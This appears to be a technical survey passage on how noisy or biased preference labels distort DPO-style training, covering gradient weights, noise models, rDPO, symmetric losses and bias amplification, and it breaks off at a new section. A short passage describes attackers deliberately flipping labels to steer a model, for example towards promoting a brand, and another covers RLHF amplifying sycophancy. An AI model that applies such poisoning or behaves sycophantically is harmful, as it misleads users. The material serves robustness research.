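# How noisy preference labels affect preference optimisation of language models: gradient drift, mode collapse and sensitivity to outliers

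## Preference labels, the training update and the kinds of label noise

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between answers. A rater sees a prompt and two answers and labels one as better, and training then shifts the model towards that answer and away from the other. Developers apply it to models that have already learned to predict text, to make their answers more helpful, safer or better written. Raters make mistakes, and many comparisons have no clear winner, so some labels are wrong or close to arbitrary. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates that noise affects more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset from Anthropic. The effect of this noise on a model depends on which labels are wrong and on how training turns a label into a change in the model's parameters.

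### From comparisons to a policy

Preference optimisation usually starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the model produces two answers to each prompt, and human labellers say which they prefer. This gives a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Sometimes another language model judges the answers instead. Many developers also reuse public datasets, so the answers need not come from the model being trained. For example, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, trained summarisation models on 64,000 human preferences between summaries that other models had written. In their own evaluations, they asked raters to compare summaries side by side, which they consider more reliable than scoring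 each summary separately.

A label records who won and nothing about by how much. To get from wins to strengths of preference, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden reward $r$ and the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

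$\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 2 gives the higher-reward response an 88% chance, and a gap of 4 gives it a 98% chance. The reward gap is the log-odds that the higher-reward response is preferred.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines the preference probability through the choice of rater, so a probability of 0.8 means that four raters in five would pick the first answer. If the fifth rater labels the pair, the dataset contains an honest label that disagrees with the majority.

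The Bradley–Terry model can also misdescribe people's preferences. Suppose raters prefer A to B and B to C, each with log-odds of 1, or 73%. The model then requires log-odds of 2 for A over C, or 88%. If only 75% of raters prefer A to C, the majority ranking is still A, B, C, but no set of rewards reproduces all three percentages. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the model fits if and only if, for every three answers, the log-odds of the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first sum to zero. Otherwise, some error remains even with a larger network or cleaner labels.

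A policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, and developers can train it on preference labels in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fit a separate reward model to the labelled pairs. The policy then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the average score while a penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. Wrong labels affect the policy only by distorting the reward model's scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead fits the policy to the pairs in one step, without a separate reward model.

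### The DPO loss and its gradient

Rafailov and colleagues obtained DPO from the RLHF objective. For any reward $r$, the policy that best trades reward against the penalty is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ (beta) is the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only reward differences, so this term cancels, and the reward gap between the two answers becomes a quantity that one can read off the policy itself. This is the margin. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the policy in training and $u(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the log-probability that an answer has gained over the reference model. Then

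$$m = \beta\,\big[u(y_w) - u(y_l)\big]$$

The DPO loss is the average of $-\log\sigma(m)$ over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log\sigma(m)]$$

Minimising it makes the recorded labels as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model.

Beta sets how far the policy must move from the reference model to express a given strength of preference. An 88% preference needs a margin of 2, so the log-ratio between the two answers must shift by 4 at a beta of 0.5 and by 20 at a beta of 0.1. Spread over an answer of 200 tokens (word pieces), a shift of 20 is 0.1 per token, or about a 10% change in each token's probability. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) point out in *Provably Robust DPO* that a beta near zero puts all of the optimal policy's probability on the answer with the highest reward, while a very large beta leaves the policy at the reference model.

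The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\big]$$

and training moves the parameters against it. The large bracket is a direction: raise the probability of the preferred answer, lower that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is a weight. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, write it as $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy, used as a Bradley–Terry model, gives to the observed label. The weight is therefore the model's own probability that the label is wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that it does real work, since a version of the method without it could make the language model degenerate.

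| Margin of the correctly labelled pair | Model's probability that the label is right | Weight | Weight if the label is flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.98 |

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is 0 and every pair gets a weight of one half, whether its label is right or wrong. As the policy learns the general pattern, the weights of correctly labelled pairs shrink. A pair with a flipped label has the opposite margin, so its weight climbs towards 1. At a margin of 4, the flipped version of a pair gets about 55 times the weight of the correct version. The weighting emphasises pairs the policy has not yet fitted, whether they are mislabelled or just hard.

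### Two other losses: IPO and SLiC

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that several methods share one form, the average of some function $f(m)$, and differ only in the function. DPO uses the logistic loss $f(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, uses a squared loss, and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses a hinge loss. In the scaling of Im and Li:

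$$f_{\text{IPO}}(m) = \left(m - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2, \qquad f_{\text{SLiC}}(m) = \max(0,\, 1 - m)$$

Conventions vary. Tang and colleagues set IPO's target at 1 instead of ½, which at the same beta asks for twice the shift in log-ratio and so amounts to halving beta. Beta values from different papers therefore do not always mean the same thing. The hinge above is also a simplification. The loss that Zhao and colleagues actually trained with contains no reference model:

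$$\max\big(0,\ \delta - \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}} \mid x)$$

The last term of the SLiC loss keeps the policy near the fine-tuned model by continuing to train it on target answers. Theoretical results about "SLiC" mostly concern the simplified hinge loss.

The losses differ in how large a margin they push towards and in how strongly they push when a pair's label contradicts the model. The table gives the strength of the push towards a larger margin, $-f'(m)$, which for DPO is the weight given earlier. A negative entry means that the update shrinks the margin.

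| Margin | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 9 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.018 | −7 | 0 |

The shapes of the gradients matter much more than their absolute sizes, which the learning rate rescales. DPO's gradient never quite reaches zero, so it keeps raising the margin of a pair that always has the same label. SLiC stops once the margin reaches 1. IPO pulls every margin towards ½, and *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises it for using this one target for every pair, however strong the true preference. The criticism is accurate for a pair with a single label. But if the same pair occurs many times and a share $p$ of its labels favours the first answer, IPO's best margin is $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$, which does reflect the strength of the preference. For a share of 80%, this margin is 0.3, while DPO's best margin is the log-odds, about 1.39.

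### Five kinds of label noise

The simplest noise model, used by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, assumes that every recorded label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) of being the reverse of the true one. This probability is called the flip rate and is below one half. For example, a rater who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia might accidentally click on the answer naming Sydney. If raters would prefer an answer with probability $p$, it is recorded as preferred with probability $(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$, so a 90% preference looks like an 82% preference at a flip rate of 0.1.

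Errors can instead be more common when the two answers are close in quality. Im and Li call a dataset uncertain when the better answer is preferred with probability $\sigma(\Delta r/\omega)$, where $\Delta r$ is the true reward gap and a larger $\omega$ (omega) moves the probability closer to 50%. For example, if two competent short poems about rain have a reward gap of 0.2, the better one is preferred 55% of the time at an omega of 1 and 52% at an omega of 2. An omega of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, so some of what is called noise here is ordinary variation in judgement. Some of that variation may also be worth keeping. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a majority label can hide serious harm to a minority, and that averaging over meaningful disagreement erases it.

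Xu and colleagues object that there are no grounds for assuming that labelling errors are independent of content. In their content-dependent model, each pair has its own flip rate, which a logistic regression predicts from the answers' lengths, their perplexity (how improbable the text is under the language model) and the policy's implicit rewards for them. For example, a tired rater will make more errors comparing two 900-word answers than comparing two single sentences. The features don't change when the two answers are swapped, so the model captures which pairs are error-prone but not a rater's bias towards one kind of answer. Raters can also have such biases. A rater who mistakes length for quality prefers a padded answer to a short correct one, and Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, give the example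 of an annotator who always favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's, whatever their quality. These errors consistently favour the same kind of answer, so collecting more labels from the same raters doesn't average them out.

An attacker may also flip labels deliberately. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers an attacker who can reverse up to $K$ labels and selects them to steer training towards a chosen policy. For example, an attacker who wants a model to recommend a certain brand might reverse the comparisons in which raters had rejected answers promoting it. The attack is easier to carry out because it requires no new pairs in the dataset, and the overall flip rate can stay very low.

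The last kind is heavy-tailed noise, in which flips stay common even between answers of very different quality. This might happen if a few raters misread the instructions and choose the worst answer, so that gibberish sometimes beats a correct solution. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues write the preference probability as $g(\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward gap and $g$ is any non-decreasing function. The logistic function gives Bradley–Terry. A function that approaches 1 more slowly, such as the Cauchy distribution's $g(z) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan z$, gives heavy tails. The table shows how often the worse answer wins under each formula; the column for random flips assumes that raters are otherwise certain.

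| Reward gap | Random flips, ε = 0.1 | Uncertain, ω = 1 (Bradley–Terry) | Uncertain, ω = 2 | Heavy-tailed (Cauchy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 45% | 48% | 44% |
| 2 | 10% | 12% | 27% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 1.8% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.005% | 0.7% | 3.2% |

The Bradley–Terry and Cauchy columns hardly differ for close pairs, but at a gap of 10 the Cauchy formula produces about 700 times as many wrong labels. Random flips are an extreme case of a heavy tail because their rate does not fall at all as the gap grows. They therefore leave wrong labels on pairs with large gaps, where the DPO update gives almost full weight to a label that contradicts a well-trained policy.

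### Four failures

Gradient drift is a systematic difference between the average update from noisy labels and the average update from clean ones. If $d$ is the bracket in the DPO gradient, a correctly labelled pair contributes $-\beta\sigma(-m)\,d$. Flipping the label swaps the two answers and changes the contribution to $+\beta\sigma(m)\,d$. Because $\sigma(-m)+\sigma(m)=1$, the flip changes the pair's gradient by exactly $\beta d$. Yang and colleagues use this identity for log-linear policies, in which fixed features of each answer determine its probability. For these policies, $d$ is the difference between the two answers' features, so the shift stays constant throughout training. If labels are flipped at random at rate $\varepsilon$, the average gradient shifts by $\varepsilon$ times the average of $\beta d$. Collecting more pairs reduces the random scatter around this shift but does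 not reduce the shift itself.

A model is overconfident when its learned margin is larger than the true preference probability warrants. Wills and colleagues show that the margin that minimises the logistic loss is the log-odds of the preference, which is infinite when raters always prefer the same answer. If 80% of raters prefer an answer, the right margin is 1.39, and a margin of 6, which corresponds to 99.8%, is overconfident. Even honest labels can cause overconfidence if each pair has only one, because an 80% preference recorded once looks like a 100% preference.

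Mode collapse is a loss of variety in what the policy generates, such as starting ten different stories with the same opening. The margin on a training pair measures how much more strongly the policy favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than the reference model does. If the preferred answer falls to half its original probability and the rejected one to a twentieth, their ratio improves tenfold and the margin grows, even though the policy now produces the preferred answer less often. This is called likelihood displacement, a possibility that Wills and colleagues also note, and the lost probability can go to answers that no rater has compared. *ECHO* (2026) reports that generation can collapse while the policy still ranks unseen pairs well, so checking for collapse requires samples of the policy's text as well as margins and ranking accuracy.

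Outlier sensitivity means that a few corrupted comparisons have too much influence on training. A flip changes the gradient in proportion to the size of $d$, which varies from pair to pair. Ten random flips among 10,000 pairs, a flip rate of 0.1%, would cause only a tiny drift on average, but ten flips chosen where $d$ is large can shift the gradient far more.

Papers often do not distinguish these failures. *PORT* (2026), which reweights individual tokens, treats bias in the learning signal and the disproportionate influence of noisy tokens as one problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that one-sided labels lead to overfitting, and that overfitting leads to policies that always give the same answer. The second step holds in their examples, which have only two to four possible answers, because an unlimited margin leaves almost no probability for the losing answers. It may not hold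 for a language model, which can write vastly more answers, most of which appear in no comparison.

The confusion can lead to wrong advice about remedies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends IPO for noisy data on the grounds that its finite target margin means "a mislabeled pair gets bounded influence", but IPO's squared loss does not bound that influence. It gives a pair with a margin of −4 a weight of 9 and one with a margin of −10 a weight of 21, whereas DPO's weight never exceeds 1. The finite target does limit overconfidence, and it keeps most margins near ½, so few flipped pairs end up strongly contradicting the policy.

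## Theory: how wrong labels change the direction of the update

A flipped label reverses a pair's push on the policy, but training follows the average push of all pairs, so the damage depends on what the other labels contribute. The calculation is simplest for a log-linear policy, which has one adjustable parameter for each of an answer's features $\psi(x,y)$:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\theta \cdot \psi(x,y)\big)$$

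Ray Chowdhury and colleagues note that a language model fits this description if developers train only its last layer, with that layer's inputs as the features.

### One flipped pair

Flipping a pair's label shifts its gradient by $\beta d$, whatever the margin. For a log-linear policy, the normalising constant cancels from $d$, leaving the fixed difference between the two answers' features, $v = \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$. For example, suppose the only features are the number of correct facts and the length in hundreds of words. If the better answer has three more correct facts and is 200 words shorter, then $v = (3, -2)$, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the flip shifts the gradient by $(0.3, -0.2)$. Training moves against the gradient, so the flip pushes the policy towards fewer correct facts and longer answers.

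Flipping a label removes an update in the right direction and adds one in the wrong direction. At a margin of 0, both have a weight of 0.5. At a margin of 4, the removed update has a weight of only 0.018, while the added one has a weight of 0.982.

Yang and colleagues use this result to compute the size of each pair's possible shift before training and to decide which pairs to trim, starting with the largest shifts. They don't need to know which labels are wrong, because swapping the two answers reverses $v$ without changing its length. They also prove that the shift equals $\beta d$ for any differentiable policy, but in a neural network $d$ changes with the parameters, so the shift is no longer constant.

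### Where training stops under random flips

Suppose raters would always prefer the same answer, and each label has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped. The average push towards a larger margin, in units of $\beta d$, is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$$

Random flips thus subtract the same amount, $\varepsilon$, from every pair's average weight. At the start of training, all margins are 0, so every average weight falls from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$. The average update still points in the same direction as with clean labels, but its length is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$, which is 0.8 when 10% of labels are flipped.

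Wrong labels change the direction of the update once the margins differ. With 10% flips, a pair that still has a margin of 0 gets an average weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5, while a pair with a margin of 4 gets −0.082 instead of 0.018. The update therefore raises the margin of the hard pair and lowers that of the easy one. For the easy pair, the correct nine tenths of the labels contribute $0.9 \times 0.018 = 0.016$, and the flipped tenth contributes $0.1 \times 0.982 = 0.098$ in the opposite direction, about six times as much.

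The average push reaches zero when $\sigma(-m) = \varepsilon$, or

$$m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With 10% of labels flipped, the margin stops growing at $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. At that margin, each correct label has a weight of 0.1 and each flipped label has a weight of 0.9. Because there are nine times as many correct labels, the opposing updates cancel. With clean labels, the margin would keep growing.

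This balance requires right and wrong labels to act on the same margin. They do if many raters label the same pair, or if many similar pairs share the features that determine their margins. If a pair has only one label and its own parameters, no other label offsets that label's effect.

### Weaker preferences

Most preferences are less than certain. If a share $p$ of raters truly prefer an answer, random flips bring the share of labels in its favour, $q$, closer to one half:

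$$q - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\big(p - \tfrac12\big)$$

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best policy under the DPO loss reproduces the observed preference probability $q$ instead of the true probability $p$, so its margin is the log-odds of $q$. For example, if 90% of raters prefer an answer and 20% of labels are flipped, the observed share is 74%, and the target margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05. At a beta of 0.1, the log-ratio between the two answers then shifts by 10.5 instead of 22.

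| True preference | Margin with clean labels | 10% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.40 |
| 100% | unlimited | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

Weak preferences shrink roughly in proportion to $1-2\varepsilon$, but strong ones shrink much more because the margin has an upper limit. With 20% flips, a 99% preference gets a margin only 0.3 larger than a 90% preference, although their true log-odds differ by 2.4. As long as the flip rate is below 50%, $q$ is above one half whenever $p$ is, so uniform flips weaken the preference on each pair without reversing it.

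Shrinkage also makes the wrong labels harder to find. A common way to clean a dataset is to discard the pairs with the largest losses partway through training. Liang and colleagues calculate how accurate the model must already be for this to work. If 30% of labels are flipped and 60% of raters agree on each of two pairs, one correctly labelled and one mislabelled, the model's preference probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their final values to guarantee a lower loss on the correctly labelled pair.

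The ceiling can also misrank answers that are compared only indirectly, through other answers. Suppose an excellent answer has a true reward of 6, a good one 4.4, a mediocre one 2.2 and gibberish 0. Raters compare the excellent answer with gibberish, the good one with the mediocre one, and the mediocre one with gibberish. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the log-odds for these comparisons are 1.38, 1.05 and 1.05. DPO can fit all three, but only by putting the good answer 2.09 above gibberish and the excellent answer 1.38 above it. The learned rewards therefore rank the good answer above the excellent one, even though every compared pair is still in the right order.

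Enough direct comparisons between the good and excellent answers would correct the order, but the rewards could no longer fit every observed preference. Those preferences would violate the condition that Wills and colleagues derived for the Bradley–Terry model. If raters also compared the good answer directly with gibberish, the log-odds after flips would be 1.34, but the path through the mediocre answer gives 2.09. Uniform flips can therefore make observed preferences inconsistent with the Bradley–Terry model even when the true preferences follow it.

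### Why rankings can survive heavy noise

When flipped labels only weaken a preference, the correct answer is still preferred, so with enough data a policy should be able to rank answers correctly despite many flips. Im and Li prove this for simplified preference data. Every prompt has the same two one-word answers, such as "yes" and "no", and "yes" is correct for half of the prompts. The model represents each prompt as a point on a high-dimensional sphere. The "yes" prompts cluster around one direction and the "no" prompts around another, and the proof assumes that the angle between these directions is large enough. The parameter $\gamma$ measures how tightly the prompts cluster.

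The proof follows the last layer for a limited number of steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its initial value. During this time, the boundary between "yes" and "no" stays close to the one set by the first update. The first update gives every pair the same weight, so it points along the difference between the average prompt labelled "yes" and the average prompt labelled "no". Random flips shorten this difference by $1-2\varepsilon$ but leave its expected direction unchanged. With $N$ prompts, the random error in the averages is of order $\sqrt{\log N/N}$. The direction is therefore reliable as long as $1-2\varepsilon$ is large compared with this error. The lemma behind the theorem requires

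$$\varepsilon \le \frac12 - \frac{3(2+\gamma)}{2\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

For tight clusters with a gamma of 2, the limit on flipped labels is 25% with 1,000 prompts, 41% with 10,000 and 49% with a million. For loose clusters with a gamma of ⅛, the limit is about 40% with a million prompts, and there is no guarantee with 10,000.

The theorem itself leaves the constant in this condition unspecified. It concludes that, with high probability, the share of new prompts the model ranks wrongly is at most

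$$c\,\exp\left(-\frac{D\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant and $D$ is the number of dimensions, 4,096 in the Llama models that Im and Li discuss. At a gamma of 1, the exponent is about −273, so the bound is practically zero. At exactly 50% flips, the labels carry no information and the expected error is one half. The error approaches that value along a nearly straight line, so a dataset with loose clusters has no safe plateau just below 50%.

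The same argument covers DPO, IPO and SLiC, because at the start of training all three push towards larger margins and weight every pair equally. It does not cover long training, in which DPO gives flipped pairs far more weight than correct ones. The error measure also depends only on whether the margin has the right sign. A policy that shrinks every 99% preference to 60% would have a perfect score, but its outputs would be quite different from those of a policy trained on clean labels. Two one-word answers are also a much easier case than real answers, which are whole texts that differ from prompt to prompt.

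Im and Li suggest that the theorem would also apply if each pair had its own flip rate, with $\varepsilon$ set to the average. This requires that the flip rates be unrelated to the prompts' content. If raters mostly mislabel the "yes" prompts about medicine, the average prompt labelled "yes" moves away from medicine, and the update changes direction even if the overall flip rate is low.

### A loss that cancels random flips

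Ray Chowdhury and colleagues remove the shrinkage by changing the loss. Let $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ be the DPO loss for a pair. They look for a new loss $\hat\ell$ whose average over random flips equals the DPO loss on the true label. This must hold whichever answer is truly better, which gives two equations:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\hat\ell(-m) = \ell(m)$$
$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell(-m) + \varepsilon\,\hat\ell(m) = \ell(-m)$$

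Multiplying the upper equation by $1-\varepsilon$ and the lower one by $\varepsilon$, and then subtracting, eliminates $\hat\ell(-m)$:

$$\hat\ell(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This is robust DPO, or rDPO. At a flip rate of 20%, it counts the loss for the recorded label 1.33 times and subtracts a third of the loss for the opposite label. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that its gradient has the same direction for each pair as DPO's, with the weight

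$$\sigma(-m) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The extra term applies to wrong labels as well as right ones, but right labels are more common, so on average it adds $(1-2\varepsilon)\times\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon) = \varepsilon$ in the right direction, exactly the amount the flips removed. Label smoothing instead subtracts $\varepsilon$ from each weight. The table shows the cancellation at a margin of 4 with 10% flips.

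| Loss | Weight of a correct label | Weight of a flipped label | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.018 | 0.982 | −0.082 |
| rDPO | 0.143 | 1.107 | 0.018 |

Each flipped pair now pushes the wrong way 13% harder than under DPO, and the update is right only on average. The opposing pushes cancel more closely as the noise grows. With 40% flips, the weights are 2.018 for correct labels and 2.982 for flipped ones, so each group pushes with a strength of about 1.2 and the net push is only 0.018. A sample with slightly more flipped labels than expected can easily reverse it.

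More data reduces this scatter. For log-linear policies, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the learned parameters is at most proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. To match the clean-label bound, rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs: 1.6 times as many at 10% flips, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. The proof assumes a fixed limit on the size of the parameters. For the resulting policy to be nearly as good as the best one, the starting model's answers must also vary in every feature that matters.

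rDPO also assumes that developers know the flip rate. In practice, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation. If developers assume a rate $\varepsilon'$, rDPO treats an observed share $q$ as a true preference of $(q-\varepsilon')/(1-2\varepsilon')$. For example, a true preference of 90% with 10% flips gives an observed share of 82%. Assuming 5% flips leaves some of the shrinkage, with a target margin of 1.78 instead of 2.20. Assuming 20% is worse, because the formula then gives 103%, which no margin can match, so training raises the margin without limit.

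Even with the right flip rate, rDPO's weight on a single label never reaches zero. At 10% flips, it never falls below 0.125. This matters for a model large enough to memorise its data. If the model can adjust the margin of each pair independently and each pair has one label, nothing offsets a wrong label, and the model learns it just as it learns a right one. DPO also learns wrong labels this way, but its weight on each label shrinks as the margin grows.

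If a step with a weight of 1 raises the margin by 1, a thousand steps on the same pair bring the margin to about 7 under DPO and about 127 under rDPO. The rDPO loss has no minimum, because it falls by roughly 0.125 for every further unit of margin. The proof rules this out by bounding the parameters. In practice, developers would have to stop early or otherwise limit how well the model can fit individual pairs.

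The cancellation also depends on flips being random. In Yang and colleagues' tests, when an attacker chose which 30% of labels to flip, rDPO ended up almost four times as far from the clean policy as ordinary DPO did.

### When one-sided noise amounts to random flips

The probability of an error may depend on which answer is better. Nishimori and colleagues model this with two flip rates, $\varepsilon_p$ for pairs in which the first-listed answer is better and $\varepsilon_n$ for the others. They argue that this asymmetric noise has the same effect on training as symmetric noise, in which both rates are equal. Only the difference between the two rewards enters the loss, so swapping the answers and reversing the label leaves the loss unchanged. One can therefore swap a random half of the pairs. Afterwards, each answer is equally likely to be the better one, and both flip rates equal

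$$\varepsilon = \pi_p\,\varepsilon_p + (1-\pi_p)\,\varepsilon_n$$

where $\pi_p$ is the share of pairs in which the first-listed answer was originally better. If this share is 80%, and raters make no errors on those pairs but mislabel half of the rest, the symmetric rate is 10%.

This works well for a rater who clicks the left-hand answer too often, as long as the software shows the answers in random order. Every pair then has the same chance of an error, whatever its answers contain.

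It does not work for raters who favour GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 40% of pairs. Raters label those pairs correctly but mislabel 40% of the others, so the overall error rate is 24%. GPT-4 then wins $40\% + 0.4 \times 60\% = 64\%$ of the recorded comparisons, and a policy that can distinguish the two styles is trained towards GPT-4's. If the same 24% error rate came from random flips, GPT-4 would win only 45%, and the policy would still be trained towards GPT-3.5's style.

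Swapping the answers doesn't change this, because every error still favours GPT-4. The proof makes the overall error rates equal, but the errors can still depend on the answers' content. The equivalence therefore holds only when the order of the answers is unrelated to their content.

The distinction also limits the remedy that Nishimori and colleagues propose. They use symmetric losses, for which $\ell(m)+\ell(-m)$ is constant. For any loss, the average over random flips is

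$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\big[\ell(m)+\ell(-m)\big]$$

With the logistic loss, the bracket is smallest at a margin of 0, so it pulls every margin towards 0. With a symmetric loss such as $\sigma(-m)$, the bracket is constant, so random flips don't change which policy is best, and developers don't need to know the flip rate. However, the best margin is then unbounded for any preference above 50%, so it no longer measures the strength of the preference. In the GPT-4 example, a symmetric loss would still favour the answer that won 64% of the recorded comparisons.

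### Errors that depend on content

Label errors can change the direction of the update even when they favour neither answer. If the flip rate is 40% for long technical answers and 5% for short chat replies, the average weights at the start are 0.1 and 0.45, instead of 0.5 for both. From the first step, the policy learns much less from the technical comparisons, so the update turns towards whatever the chat comparisons reward, although no individual preference reverses.

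One-sided errors can reverse preferences even if each flip rate is below one half. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, give each pair two rates: $\varepsilon_0$ when the first answer is truly preferred and $\varepsilon_1$ when the second is. The observed share for the first answer is then

$$q = (1-\varepsilon_0)\,p + \varepsilon_1\,(1-p)$$

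For example, suppose 70% of careful raters would prefer a short correct answer to a padded one. Hurried raters reverse 45% of the preferences for the short answer but only 5% of the preferences for the padded one, because the padded answer looks more thorough. The short answer then wins $0.55 \times 0.7 + 0.05 \times 0.3 = 40\%$ of comparisons, and its target margin changes from 0.85 to −0.41.

One can also describe such a bias as an extra reward, as *ABC-Align* (2026) does in a synthetic experiment with 20 features. The experiment gives the true reward a direction $w$ in feature space and a biased labeller the direction $w + \mu v$, where $v$ is a random direction and $\mu$ (mu) sets the strength of the bias. A model that fits this labeller perfectly learns $w + \mu v$, and more labels make that estimate more certain without removing the bias. For instance, if raters add a reward of 1 to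 the longer answer, they reverse exactly those pairs in which the shorter answer is better by less than 1. All other pairs keep the same winner, but the margin is wrong by 1 whenever the two answers differ in length.

DPO can greatly amplify a small bias. An extra reward of $b$ for some attribute multiplies the optimal policy's odds of producing an answer with that attribute, rather than an otherwise identical answer without it, by $e^{b/\beta}$. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of a bias that moves a preference from 50% to 53%. This is an extra reward of 0.12, which at a beta of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by 3.3.

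Whether a behaviour becomes more common also depends on what else raters reward. Sycophancy, for example, is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that optimisation initially increases sycophancy if the starting model's agreeing answers have a higher average learned reward than its other answers. If raters like agreement but care more about accuracy, and the agreeing answers are much less accurate, their average reward can be lower, in which case sycophancy initially falls.

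In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) tested the amplification with a bias of known size. They signed every answer in an existing dataset with a first name that signalled gender and race. Sixty simulated annotators then voted on the pairs, with an average bias of about 1 for each of two attributes. An annotator with a bias of 1 would choose the favoured name 73% of the time if the answers were otherwise equal. DPO raised the policy's probability of producing the favoured kind of name from 0.5 to 0.96.

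Ferrara and colleagues' remedy, BA-DPO, adds a bias parameter $b$ to the margin when the two answers differ in the attribute, which changes a pair's weight to $\sigma(-m-b)$. A vote for the favoured attribute then counts for less, because the bias explains part of it, and a vote against the attribute counts for more. BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the shift in the simulated data and, with real annotators, about half of the increase in length that DPO caused. However, developers must declare the attribute in advance. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only one of the two attributes, the policy kept the other bias and part of the declared one.

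Qu and colleagues' method needs no such declaration. It learns how much weight to give each pair by checking whether the model's preferences stay the same when the prompt is translated into Chinese and back. But a preference for longer answers would probably remain after the translation, so this check may miss the errors that raters share.

Ferrara and colleagues prove that one can work out from the votes how much more biased one annotator is than another, but not how biased the annotators are on average. If every annotator favours longer answers equally, the votes could come from a shared bias or from longer answers really being better. By default, the method leaves such an attribute about as common as it was in the reference model, but developers can set a different target. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of target normative.

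## Theory: why one-sided labels produce overconfident policies

Most preference datasets contain each pair once, with a hard label that records only which answer won. The winning answer then has 100% of the recorded votes, so the DPO loss for every pair is lowest at an infinite margin, even if every label is correct.

### The infinite target

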